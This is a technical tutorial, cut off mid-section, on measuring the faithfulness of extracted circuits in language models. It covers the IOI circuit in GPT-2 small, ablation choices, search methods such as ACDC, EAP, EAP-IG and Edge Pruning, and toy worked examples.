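# How to measure whether an extracted circuit reproduces a language model's behaviour

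## What a circuit is and what it means for one to be faithful

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's parts produce its behaviour. A large language model has too many parts to follow at once, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and look for the small piece of the model that produces it, called a circuit. They may have picked the wrong piece or only part of the right one, so they test the circuit by replacing everything outside it with values that carry no useful information about the task and checking whether the model still behaves as before. The circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it does.

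Explaining one behaviour at a time is less ambitious than reverse-engineering a whole model, and by the end of 2026 two of the large laboratories had moved away from the more ambitious goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on making advanced AI go well. They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, though they could not rule it out and did not want others to stop trying. Anthropic's team has made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) describes a long-term agenda of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but reports a substantial shift over the past year towards work likely to help AI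 safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs catches less.

Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which he presents as a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. The Google DeepMind team credits the field's practical successes to understanding that is "highly-incomplete but useful". A circuit is an explanation of this kind, partial by design, so somebody has to check how much of the behaviour it covers.

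### A language model as a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the first token is about 2.7 times as probable as the second, whatever the other logits are.

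Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, so a head at the last word can use information from the third. It also contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of overwriting the vector it receives. All later components take the residual stream as their input.

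Since every step is an addition, one can write the running total out in full. Call each attention head and each MLP layer a node, and treat the token vectors at the start as a node too. Then the input to a node $v$ is

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u$$

where $z_u$ is the output of node $u$. Every earlier node contributes its own term to the sum, and so every earlier node has a direct connection, an edge, to $v$, even with ten layers in between. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorised view. It computes the same thing as the usual layer-by-layer description. What it adds is the option of changing what one node receives from one other node while leaving the rest of the sum alone.

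Circuit researchers have studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than any other model. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. An edge connects a source to a component that takes the source's output as input. A head in the first layer has only one source, the token vectors. A head in the second layer has 14: the token vectors, the 12 heads of the first layer and the first MLP layer. A head in the last layer has 144. Heads in the same layer do not feed each other, but they do feed that layer's MLP. Adding up the sources for all the heads, the MLP layers and the final step that produces the logits gives 11,611 edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 because it counts the edges into each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

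That is well below 32,491. You get the larger figure only if you count each head as three destinations, because a head computes a query, a key and a value from its input. The query and key together determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what information it brings over. An edge into a head's query is then a different edge from one into its value. This matters when comparing circuit sizes across papers, because 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small is 325 edges if each head counts as three destinations and 116 if it counts as one.

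A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges in a model's computational graph that still connects the input to the logits. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, but some researchers use finer-grained units, such as single neurons or "features", which are meaningful directions in the model's internal space. Some also tie each node to a position in the text, so a head may belong to the circuit at the last word but not at the others.

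### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied a task they call indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives a prompt like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary". You can solve every prompt of this type by finding all the names so far, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) was 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about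 35 times as probable as "John".

This is a clean prompt: it calls for the behaviour. To study the behaviour, researchers pair it with a corrupted prompt, which differs as little as possible but calls for another answer or for none. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name:

> When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to

Now no name occurs twice, and the model assigns roughly equal probability to "Mary" and "John". The two prompts have the same grammar and length, and both should be completed with a name, so any difference in a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) has to do with the repeated name. Wang and colleagues corrupt the prompt more heavily by filling the same sentence template with three unrelated names, which also removes the original "Mary" and "John".

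Hanna and colleagues built pairs for several other tasks in the same way. The corrupted prompt in these pairs usually has a definite answer of its own.

| Behaviour | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | What changes in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | The key on the cabinet | "are" becomes "is" |
| Naming a country | Tirana, the capital of | Brasilia, the capital of | "Albania" becomes "Brazil" |
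| Choosing a later year | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | The same, with 1701 for 1741 | end years before 1741 become possible |

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI with 26 attention heads in seven classes. It includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Three of the classes carry out most of the recipe. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry this signal to the last position in the prompt, where name mover heads copy an earlier name to the output. The signal makes the name movers attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary".

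### What faithfulness requires

Ablating a node or an edge means replacing its activation so that it no longer carries its normal information. The replacement is often its activation on a corrupted prompt, or its average activation over many such prompts.

Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if one can ablate every edge outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues require the circuit to perform the task as well as the whole model, and they ablate nodes rather than edges. For IOI, one runs the clean prompt while giving most of the model activations that lack the answer, then checks whether "Mary" still scores higher than "John" by the usual margin. The scale runs from a circuit with no edges, which gives the same result as running the full model on the corrupted prompt, to a circuit with every edge, which gives the full model's result on the clean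 prompt.

Real circuits fall between these, so faithfulness comes in degrees. The IOI circuit's average logit difference differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, which Wang and colleagues report as 87% of the model's performance. They ablated only attention heads and left every MLP layer running as normal, although they found that the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed. "Everything outside the circuit" therefore covers only parts that the researchers chose to include in the graph.

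Researchers test a circuit for faithfulness because they study it to learn about the model. Suppose a set of heads fails the test, and the logit difference collapses once the rest of the model is ablated. An account of how those heads work together may still be correct, but it doesn't explain how the full model arrived at "Mary". Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is what justifies studying the circuit in place of the full model, and that conclusions from an unfaithful circuit can mislead.

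A circuit that includes the whole model is perfectly faithful by definition, so a faithfulness score is informative only alongside the circuit's size. For example, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the model's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance.

Faithfulness also has little to do with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. The find-and-discard recipe for IOI is highly plausible because a person might solve the puzzle that way, but that is no evidence that GPT-2 small does. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although removing them should ruin performance if they are the heads that output the answer. Other heads had taken over their function, and Wang and colleagues added these to the circuit as "backup name mover heads". A circuit can also be faithful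 but make sense to nobody, because adding edges tends to make a circuit both more faithful and harder to interpret.

The test for faithfulness is also indirect. Miller and colleagues say they want an explanation that reflects the model's underlying reasoning process, but like everyone else who runs this test, they measure how similar the circuit's outputs are to the model's. Similar outputs are evidence of a shared mechanism, but a circuit could also match the model's answers while leaving out part of how the model reaches them.

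For this reason, Wang and colleagues add two conditions to faithfulness. Completeness means the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backup heads. Minimality means it has no unnecessary parts.

### What a score is a score of

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the task, the ablation and the output measure as well as on the circuit. Miller and colleagues re-scored the IOI circuit under a range of reasonable-looking procedures. In one variant they ablated edges, which arguably fits the original hypothesis better than the node ablation Wang and colleagues had used. The median score for the same circuit rose from about 87% to well over 100%.

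The choice of ablation determines how much of the task the circuit has to perform. If the replacement values are averages over the three-name prompts, the ablated heads still carry the information that a name should come next, because those prompts also require a name at the end. The circuit then only has to supply which name. If the replacement values are all zero, that information is lost, and the circuit also has to compute that a name is due. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task cannot be separated from the ablation, and that a researcher should decide which of these two tasks the circuit is supposed to perform before choosing an ablation.

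In practice, the task is a particular set of prompts. The same circuit scored consistently higher on prompts where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went...") than on prompts where it comes second, although a reader would consider both the same task.

The logit difference compares the logits of only two tokens. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of 49% on average, so about half of the probability goes to other words. A circuit could preserve the gap between "Mary" and "John" and still distribute that other half very differently from the model. A measure that covers the whole distribution would capture this error.

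The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness is the share of GPT-2 small's average logit difference that remains when averages over three-name prompts replace the outputs of attention heads at all positions where the circuit doesn't include them. The measurement uses prompts from 15 templates and leaves all MLP layers intact. Without these details, a researcher would not have enough information to reproduce the number.

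## How circuits are found, and what the search already optimises

Any subset of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges could be the circuit, and the number of subsets has 9,781 digits, so nobody can run every candidate and pick the most faithful. The aim itself is easy to write down. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state it as an optimisation problem:

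$$\arg\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D(p_G \,\|\, p_C)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ \ge\ c$$

$G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $|G|$ and $|C|$ are the number of edges in each. $p_G$ is the full model's next-token probabilities, and $p_C$ is the same probabilities when everything outside the circuit is ablated. $D$ measures the difference between these two distributions, averaged over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues use KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constraint sets a minimum sparsity $c$, so the circuit can keep at most a fraction $1-c$ of the model's edges.

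$D$ is itself a faithfulness score, so a circuit found by minimising it directly will score well partly because the search selected for that score. If the search uses a proxy for $D$ instead, the circuit's score is unknown until someone runs the circuit.

A toy example helps distinguish the methods. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads feed an MLP layer that acts as an OR gate. If the heads output $x$ and $y$, the gate computes $\min(1, x+y)$, so it outputs 1 if at least one head does. On the clean prompt both heads output 1, and ablating a head's edge sets its value to 0. The correct circuit contains both edges.

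### Testing one edge at a time

Activation patching is the most direct search. The researcher runs the full model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output $z'_u$ of every node $u$. They then run it on the clean prompt, but replace $z_u$ with the stored $z'_u$ in the input of a single later node $v$. They measure the change in the logit difference (or another metric), restore the edge from $u$ to $v$, and repeat this for the next edge. The circuit consists of the edges whose effect exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

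This takes a forward pass for every edge and prompt pair, which is slow but feasible for GPT-2 small. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has 3.9 million edges.

The search never runs the circuit it returns. It measures the effect of removing one edge while keeping the other 32,490, whereas the faithfulness test removes nearly all of them at once. In the toy gate, ablating either edge alone leaves the output at 1, because the other head still supplies a 1. Activation patching therefore finds that each edge has zero effect and discards both, and the resulting circuit outputs 0.

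Real models contain such gates. The backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit are one example, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another inside a single attention head. Suppose the head gives three positions the attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If you ablate the attention score of the first position, the softmax moves the weight to the second, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if you ablate both scores. Edin and colleagues found this effect in all the models and inputs they examined.

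Bhaskar and colleagues ablated each edge in four GPT-2 circuits twice, once in the full model and once in the circuit, and compared the effects. For edges that mattered to the full model, the two effects were almost proportional. But ablating some edges had no effect on the full model and a small effect on the circuit, and a search that tests edges one at a time would discard these edges.

### ACDC: removing edges in sequence

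ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, tests each edge in a model that has already lost others:

1. Start with the full graph $H = G$ and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn. Ablate the edge together with everything removed so far, giving a smaller graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Remove the edge for good if $D_{\text{KL}}(G\|H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\|H) < \tau$. Otherwise restore it.

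$H$ is a candidate circuit at every stage, and its KL divergence from the full model is its faithfulness score on the search prompts. ACDC therefore optimises this score directly, but greedily, because it never reconsiders an edge.

The threshold $\tau$ limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence, but the increases can add up to as much as $N\tau$ after $N$ removals. Researchers therefore still have to measure the faithfulness of the final circuit. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model with 1,377 edges that predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. With $\tau = 0.005$, it kept 258 edges and ended at a KL divergence of 0.33. With $\tau = 0.095$, it kept 34 edges and ended at 1.2. The smaller circuit had an average logit difference of −1.7, against 0.48 for the full model, so on average it preferred the wrong name.

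In the toy gate, ACDC removes the first edge it tests because the output stays at 1 without it. The other edge now carries the whole signal, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful but includes only one of the gate's two inputs, and the search order determines which. Conmy and colleagues got this result when they ran ACDC on the toy model, and they also found a language task on which edge order changed how well ACDC performed.

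They preferred KL divergence to the logit difference as the search metric because a subgraph's logit difference can overshoot the model's. In one IOI run with an early version that maximised the logit difference, the subgraph's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, falling both below and above the full model's. If the search instead tries to match the model's value, whether an edge looks useful depends on whether the subgraph is above or below that value when the edge is tested.

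### EAP: estimating every effect from one gradient

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces thousands of separate experiments with one calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the model as if it responded to small changes in a straight line. The slope at the clean prompt then gives an estimate of what ablating the edge from $u$ to $v$ would do:

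$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

$L$ is a loss, usually the logit difference with its sign reversed, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$. A positive score means that ablating the edge would hurt performance on the task. The method is fast because ablating an edge shifts the input of $v$ by exactly $z'_u - z_u$, so a single gradient at $v$ can be used to score every edge into $v$. Scoring all the edges takes one forward pass on the corrupted prompt and one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt. On 200 IOI prompts this took Bhaskar and colleagues 21 seconds, while ACDC took over five hours.

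On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were only weakly related to true activation patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overstated them about twofold. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the layers downstream of the change, which respond nonlinearly. The largest missing term is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in a component's activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. This term can be computed with one extra backward pass, and where it is as large as the original estimate, that estimate is unreliable. Adding the term corrects only the estimated effect of changing one component. When several components change together, each pair contributes a further term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$, which a ranking of single components ignores however accurate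 it is.

EAP fails completely where the gradient is zero. Suppose a single edge carries the value 2 into a component that computes $\min(1, x)$, and the corrupted value is 0. Ablating the edge changes the output from 1 to 0, so activation patching finds the edge. But the function's slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0 even though the output depends entirely on it.

### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient along the way

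Hanna and colleagues fixed this by measuring the slope at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. They borrowed the idea from integrated gradients, an older method for finding which input tokens matter to a prediction, and called the result EAP-IG:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. The model runs on blends of these vectors that don't correspond to any actual text. With $m = 1$ the formula reduces to EAP.

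In the flat example with $m = 5$, if the edge's value changes linearly with the blend, it passes through 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

The OR gate has the same shape, since it computes $\min(1, x+y)$ and the clean sum is 2. EAP scores both of its edges 0. EAP-IG scores each of them 0.4, because blending the prompts moves both heads at once and brings the sum into the range where it affects the output. So EAP-IG can find edges that exact activation patching misses. This may partly explain why, in Hanna and colleagues' tests, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, even though EAP-IG did not estimate true patching effects consistently better. They point out that EAP-IG was better at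 identifying the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Five steps were more than enough for EAP-IG, and three would probably have been enough.

Flat gradients also prevent EAP from using KL divergence as its loss. EAP takes the gradient at the clean prompt with nothing ablated, so the model's output is compared with itself and the KL divergence is 0. KL divergence is never negative, so this is its minimum. The gradient there is zero, and all 32,491 edges would score 0. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because its blended prompts give outputs that differ from the clean one, so the gradient is not zero everywhere.

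### From scores to a circuit

EAP and EAP-IG rank edges, and a further step is needed to turn the ranking into a connected circuit. Syed and colleagues took the $n$ edges with the highest absolute scores, but some of these don't lie on a path from the input to the output. A node with no outgoing edge in the circuit can't affect the output. A node with no incoming edge receives only corrupted values, so it produces the same corrupted output as it would outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues delete both kinds of node, along with their edges, and repeat until none remain.

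This clean-up can remove an entire circuit. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, which is essential for the task, and many of the nodes it selected had no inputs. The clean-up removed every edge from its circuits of 100 and 200 edges, and reduced its circuit of 1,000 edges to 807. Researchers may therefore end up scoring a smaller circuit than the one they asked for.

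Greedy selection avoids part of the problem by starting from the logits and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node it adds then has a path to the output, though some may still lack inputs. However, it cannot add a high-scoring edge early in the model until it has added lower-scoring edges further on. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the greedy procedure with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges. Total scores rose considerably but faithfulness did not, which suggests that the scores themselves are the weak point.

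Edges can be selected by absolute or signed score. In the IOI task, some heads lower the correct name's logit, and their edges have negative scores. Selecting by signed score leaves these edges out and gives a circuit that performs the task better, possibly better than the full model. Hanna and colleagues select by absolute score, which keeps them, because these heads are part of how the model behaves. Nikankin and colleagues found that absolute scores can let in too many negative edges, so they reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive ones. They chose that share for each model and task by checking faithfulness on validation prompts, so their selection step also optimises the faithfulness score, even though EAP-IG never computed it.

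### Edge Pruning: learning a mask

Bhaskar and colleagues' own method, Edge Pruning, minimises $D$ with all the edges in play at once. Gradient descent can't work directly with edges that are either in or out, so they give every edge a mask $\mu_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, which blends its clean and corrupted activations:

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \big[\mu_{uv}\, z_u + (1-\mu_{uv})\, z'_u\big]$$

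An edge with a mask of 1 works as normal and one with a mask of 0 is fully ablated. The model's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the masks. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}(p_G\|p_C) + \lambda_1 (t-s) + \lambda_2 (t-s)^2$$

where $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ a target that rises during training. The masks move to reduce the loss, while $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ move to increase it, which keeps up the pressure to meet the target. Because runs tend to settle slightly below $t$, the authors often set its final value above 1, a sparsity that no circuit can reach.

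A mask that stops at 0.6 is not much use, so the method pushes masks towards the ends. It draws each one at random during training:

$$\mu = \min\!\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,q - 0.1)\big), \qquad q = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{r}{1-r} + \log\alpha\right)$$

Here $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into that range, and $\log\alpha$ is the parameter that training adjusts. The method stretches $q$ slightly beyond the range and then clips it, so many masks are exactly 0 or 1. Each node also has a mask, and an edge's effective mask is its own mask multiplied by its source node's mask. The method had difficulty reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone.

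Edge Pruning trains its masks together, so it can respond to interactions that single-edge scores miss. But its objective doesn't reward keeping both edges of the OR gate, because the output is already correct with one edge at 1 and the other at 0, and the sparsity term favours keeping only one. Subnetwork Probing, an earlier method that learns masks over nodes, also kept only one of the two inputs when Conmy and colleagues tried it on their toy gate.

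Researchers can also combine the approaches. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that initialises Edge Pruning's masks with EAP-IG scores.

### Rounding and overfitting

When training ends, some masks are still fractions. Edge Pruning takes the average mask value as the share of edges to keep, then searches for the threshold, usually between 0.2 and 0.8, that keeps that share. Masks above the threshold become 1 and the rest become 0.

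Rounding the masks can change a trained circuit's output or size. Suppose both edges of the OR gate end with a mask of 0.5. Each passes on half of its signal, so the output adds up to 1, which is correct. Rounding both masks down changes the output to 0, while rounding both up keeps it at 1 but leaves the circuit with twice as many edges as the sparsity term counted. A reported score should therefore come from the rounded circuit, never from the final training loss.

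Some newer methods use masks of exactly 0 or 1 whenever they run the model. *SafeSeek* (2026), which looks for circuits behind safety behaviour, does this and passes gradients to an underlying continuous mask as if it had not been rounded. DiscoGP, described in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), does the same. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also applies a step function during training, but its loss rewards correct answers and small circuits, not agreement with the full model. Under that loss, a circuit that outperforms the model would count as a success even though it is unfaithful.

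Overfitting is a more serious worry, because a mask method has one adjustable number per edge. For IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues trained more than 32,000 edge masks on 200 prompts. To test how far a search can go wrong, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained model's weights until it lost a behaviour, then searched it for a circuit that reproduced the original model's outputs. No such circuit should exist. All the methods did much better on the intact model, but Subnetwork Probing still had some success on the scrambled one, especially when it ablated activations by setting them to zero, so a mask can to some extent build a behaviour out of parts that don't perform it.

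The remedy is to score the circuit on prompts that were not used in the search. Earlier work had mostly used the same prompts for both, but Bhaskar and colleagues tested their IOI circuits on 36,084 new ones. Even with new prompts, the test is not fully independent of the search if both use the same type of ablation. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuits with resample ablation. They found that circuits found with resample ablation scored better than those found with mean ablation. They had expected this, partly because the search conditions were then closer to the test conditions.

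## Running the circuit without the rest of the model

A search returns a list of edges. To score the list, a researcher has to make the model compute its answer through those edges alone. Transformers aren't built to run this way, because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream. In a circuit run, each head may need a different input, depending on which of its incoming edges the circuit keeps.

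### The circuit run, step by step

Hanna and colleagues run a circuit on a pair of prompts like this:

1. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store the output $z'_u$ of every node $u$, including the token vectors.
2. Start a new run on the clean prompt and work through the nodes in order, from the token vectors to the logits.
3. Give each node $v$ the input below, where $e$ is the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $i_e$ is 1 if the circuit includes that edge and 0 if it doesn't. Let $v$ compute its own output $z_v$ from this input.
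4. Read off the logits and compare them with the full model's logits on the clean prompt.

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\,i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u\,\big]$$

This is the Edge Pruning sum with every mask set to 0 or 1. If a head counts as three destinations, its query, key and value each get a separate sum. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, because each stored output replaces the output at the same position.

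The same input can be written as the ordinary residual stream plus a correction for the missing edges:

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u} z_u + \sum_{e \text{ outside the circuit}} (z'_u - z_u)$$

This version is often easier to program because the model's code already computes the first sum. Miller and colleagues released a library, AutoCircuit, that runs edge ablations quickly.

The symbol $z_u$ means the output of $u$ during the circuit run, not its output when the full model reads the clean prompt, as Hanna and colleagues note in a footnote. The two can differ because some of the inputs to $u$ may be corrupted during the circuit run. If a programmer uses cached clean outputs for $z_u$, each node's input no longer depends on anything that happened earlier in the run. The logits then depend only on the edges that lead directly into them, regardless of what else is in the circuit.

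### A worked example

Take a model with one input $x$, two nodes and an output:

$$A = x, \qquad B = A + x, \qquad \text{output} = A + B$$

The clean input is 2 and the corrupted input is 0. The full model outputs 6 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose a researcher claims that the signal goes from $x$ to $A$, from $A$ to $B$, and from $B$ to the output. This circuit has three of the model's five edges and leaves out $x \to B$ and $A \to \text{output}$.

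| Run | $A$ | $B$ | Output | Share of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, clean input | 2 | 4 | 6 | 100% |
| Full model, corrupted input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Clean input, ablating the two unclaimed edges | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| Clean input, ablating every node outside the circuit | 2 | 4 | 6 | 100% |
| Corrupted input, with the cached clean value of $B$ patched into $B \to \text{output}$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 67% |

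The input can reach the output through $A$ and then $B$, through $B$ alone, or through $A$ alone. Each path contributes 2. The circuit includes only the path through both nodes, so edge ablation gives the correct result, 2.

Node ablation changes nothing here because the only nodes, $A$ and $B$, are both in the circuit. The two paths the circuit leaves out still add 2 each to the output, so the circuit scores 100% even though it accounts for only a third of it.

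Patching the cached value of $B$ leaks in a less obvious way. The model computed that value, 4, on the clean input, when $B$ received $x$ directly as well as through $A$, so it already includes the contribution of the unclaimed edge $x \to B$. The other unclaimed edge, $A \to \text{output}$, carries 0 because $A$ is corrupted in this run, so the total is 4 instead of 6.

Code with the caching mistake also gives 4. The obvious sanity checks don't catch the mistake, because the faulty code still gives 6 for a circuit with every edge and 0 for a circuit with no edges. A better check is to delete $x \to A$ from the circuit. Nothing clean can then reach $B$, so correct code gives 0, while the faulty code still gives 4.

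### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe such a test in terms of six choices. The right-hand column shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they tested the IOI circuit.

| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLP layers; separate query, key and value inputs; neurons; learned features | heads |
| Component | nodes, edges, or branches (whole paths from input to output) | nodes |
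| Value | zero, noise, mean or resample | mean |
| Token positions | all positions, or only those the circuit specifies | specified positions |
| Direction | ablate clean activations in a clean run, or restore them in a corrupted run | ablate |
| Set | the circuit, or its complement (everything outside it) | complement |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two made all six choices the same way. The replacement value is a large enough subject to treat separately. The other five choices determine which parts of the model can still pass a clean signal.

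Branches are the strictest choice of component to ablate, because an edge circuit can contain paths that nobody claimed. If a researcher claims two paths that cross at one node, the circuit has two edges into that node and two out of it, so the signal can take any of four paths. Branch ablation can keep the two claimed paths and block the other two. However, the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers. Miller and colleagues left branches out of their experiments for this reason.

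Combining direction and set gives four designs, each with a different target. The last column shows each design applied to the toy circuit at the level of edges.

| Prompt and intervention | Set | Target | Toy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, ablate clean activations | circuit | destroy performance | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, restore clean activations | circuit | restore performance | 6 |
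| Clean prompt, ablate clean activations | complement | maintain performance | 2 |
| Corrupted prompt, restore clean activations | complement | keep the model unable to do the task | 4 |

The toy circuit passes both tests that intervene on the circuit and fails both tests that intervene on its complement. Ablating the circuit brings the output down to 0 because cutting $x \to A$ corrupts $A$, and with it the value that $A$ sends to the output along an edge outside the circuit. Restoring the circuit brings the output back to 6 because $A$ becomes clean again and sends its value along that same edge, which is not blocked, while the cached value of $B$ supplies the other 4. So neither test can show that the circuit is missing two edges.

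Researchers measure how close a circuit comes to the full model's output either by restoring the circuit or by ablating everything outside it. Miller and colleagues point out that only the second method ensures that the clean signal flows through the circuit alone. Hanna and colleagues use this method. Ablating the circuit itself tests whether the model can do without it.

### Nodes, edges and positions in the IOI circuit

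The IOI circuit's 87% comes from node ablation, although Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of edges between heads at particular token positions. Node ablation keeps every connection between the heads in the circuit, including connections that aren't among the specified edges. For example, the circuit has no direct edge from its previous-token heads to the name movers, but in the test these heads could still feed the name movers directly. Node ablation is therefore equivalent to edge ablation of a larger circuit that includes every edge between kept nodes.

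Miller and colleagues got a median score well over 100% from edge ablation at the specified positions, which means that on a typical prompt the circuit preferred the right name by a wider margin than GPT-2 small does. The leak made the score too high in the toy model, but closing the leak in GPT-2 small raised the score further, so the unclaimed connections were presumably lowering the logit difference on balance. Changing the toy model's output to $B - 1.5A$ produces the same effect. The full model then gives $4 - 3 = 1$, and node ablation also gives 1, a score of 100%. Edge ablation removes the negative contribution from $A$ and gives 2, a score of 200%. A score above 100% is therefore no better than one that falls short by the same amount, because both show that the circuit has left out connections that affect the answer.

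A circuit's score also depends on whether the ablation distinguishes between token positions. The IOI circuit's scores were consistently lower when Miller and colleagues ablated at all positions without distinguishing the ones the circuit specifies. But for the circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation, scores dropped sharply when they took positions into account. Heimersheim and Janiak, who discovered that circuit, had specified both edges and positions but tested neither, since they ablated whole nodes and treated all positions alike. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit's components contribute significantly at positions the published circuit doesn't mention.

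They recommend testing a circuit in the terms used to define it. A circuit defined as a set of edges needs edge ablations, and if it also specifies token positions, the ablations must distinguish between positions. They don't think the other choices always have one correct answer. The rule matters most to readers of a published score. A score of 87% from node ablation validly measures 26 heads with all the connections between them, but it isn't evidence for any particular diagram of those connections.

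A test can also deliberately cover only one position. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. The proposed mechanism stores information at the label tokens and reads it out at the query, the item the model has to label. At the query, the test keeps 67 heads and the late MLP layers and replaces the output of every other head. All earlier positions run as in the full model, so the stored information is intact even if the circuit could not have produced it. The paper states that the test validates only the readout, and it relies on separate experiments for the storage.

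### Neurons and learned features as nodes

A head or an MLP layer usually does many unrelated jobs, so even a faithful circuit made of them may be hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore use smaller units. An MLP layer turns its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and combines the results into its output. Each number in this list is the activation of one neuron.

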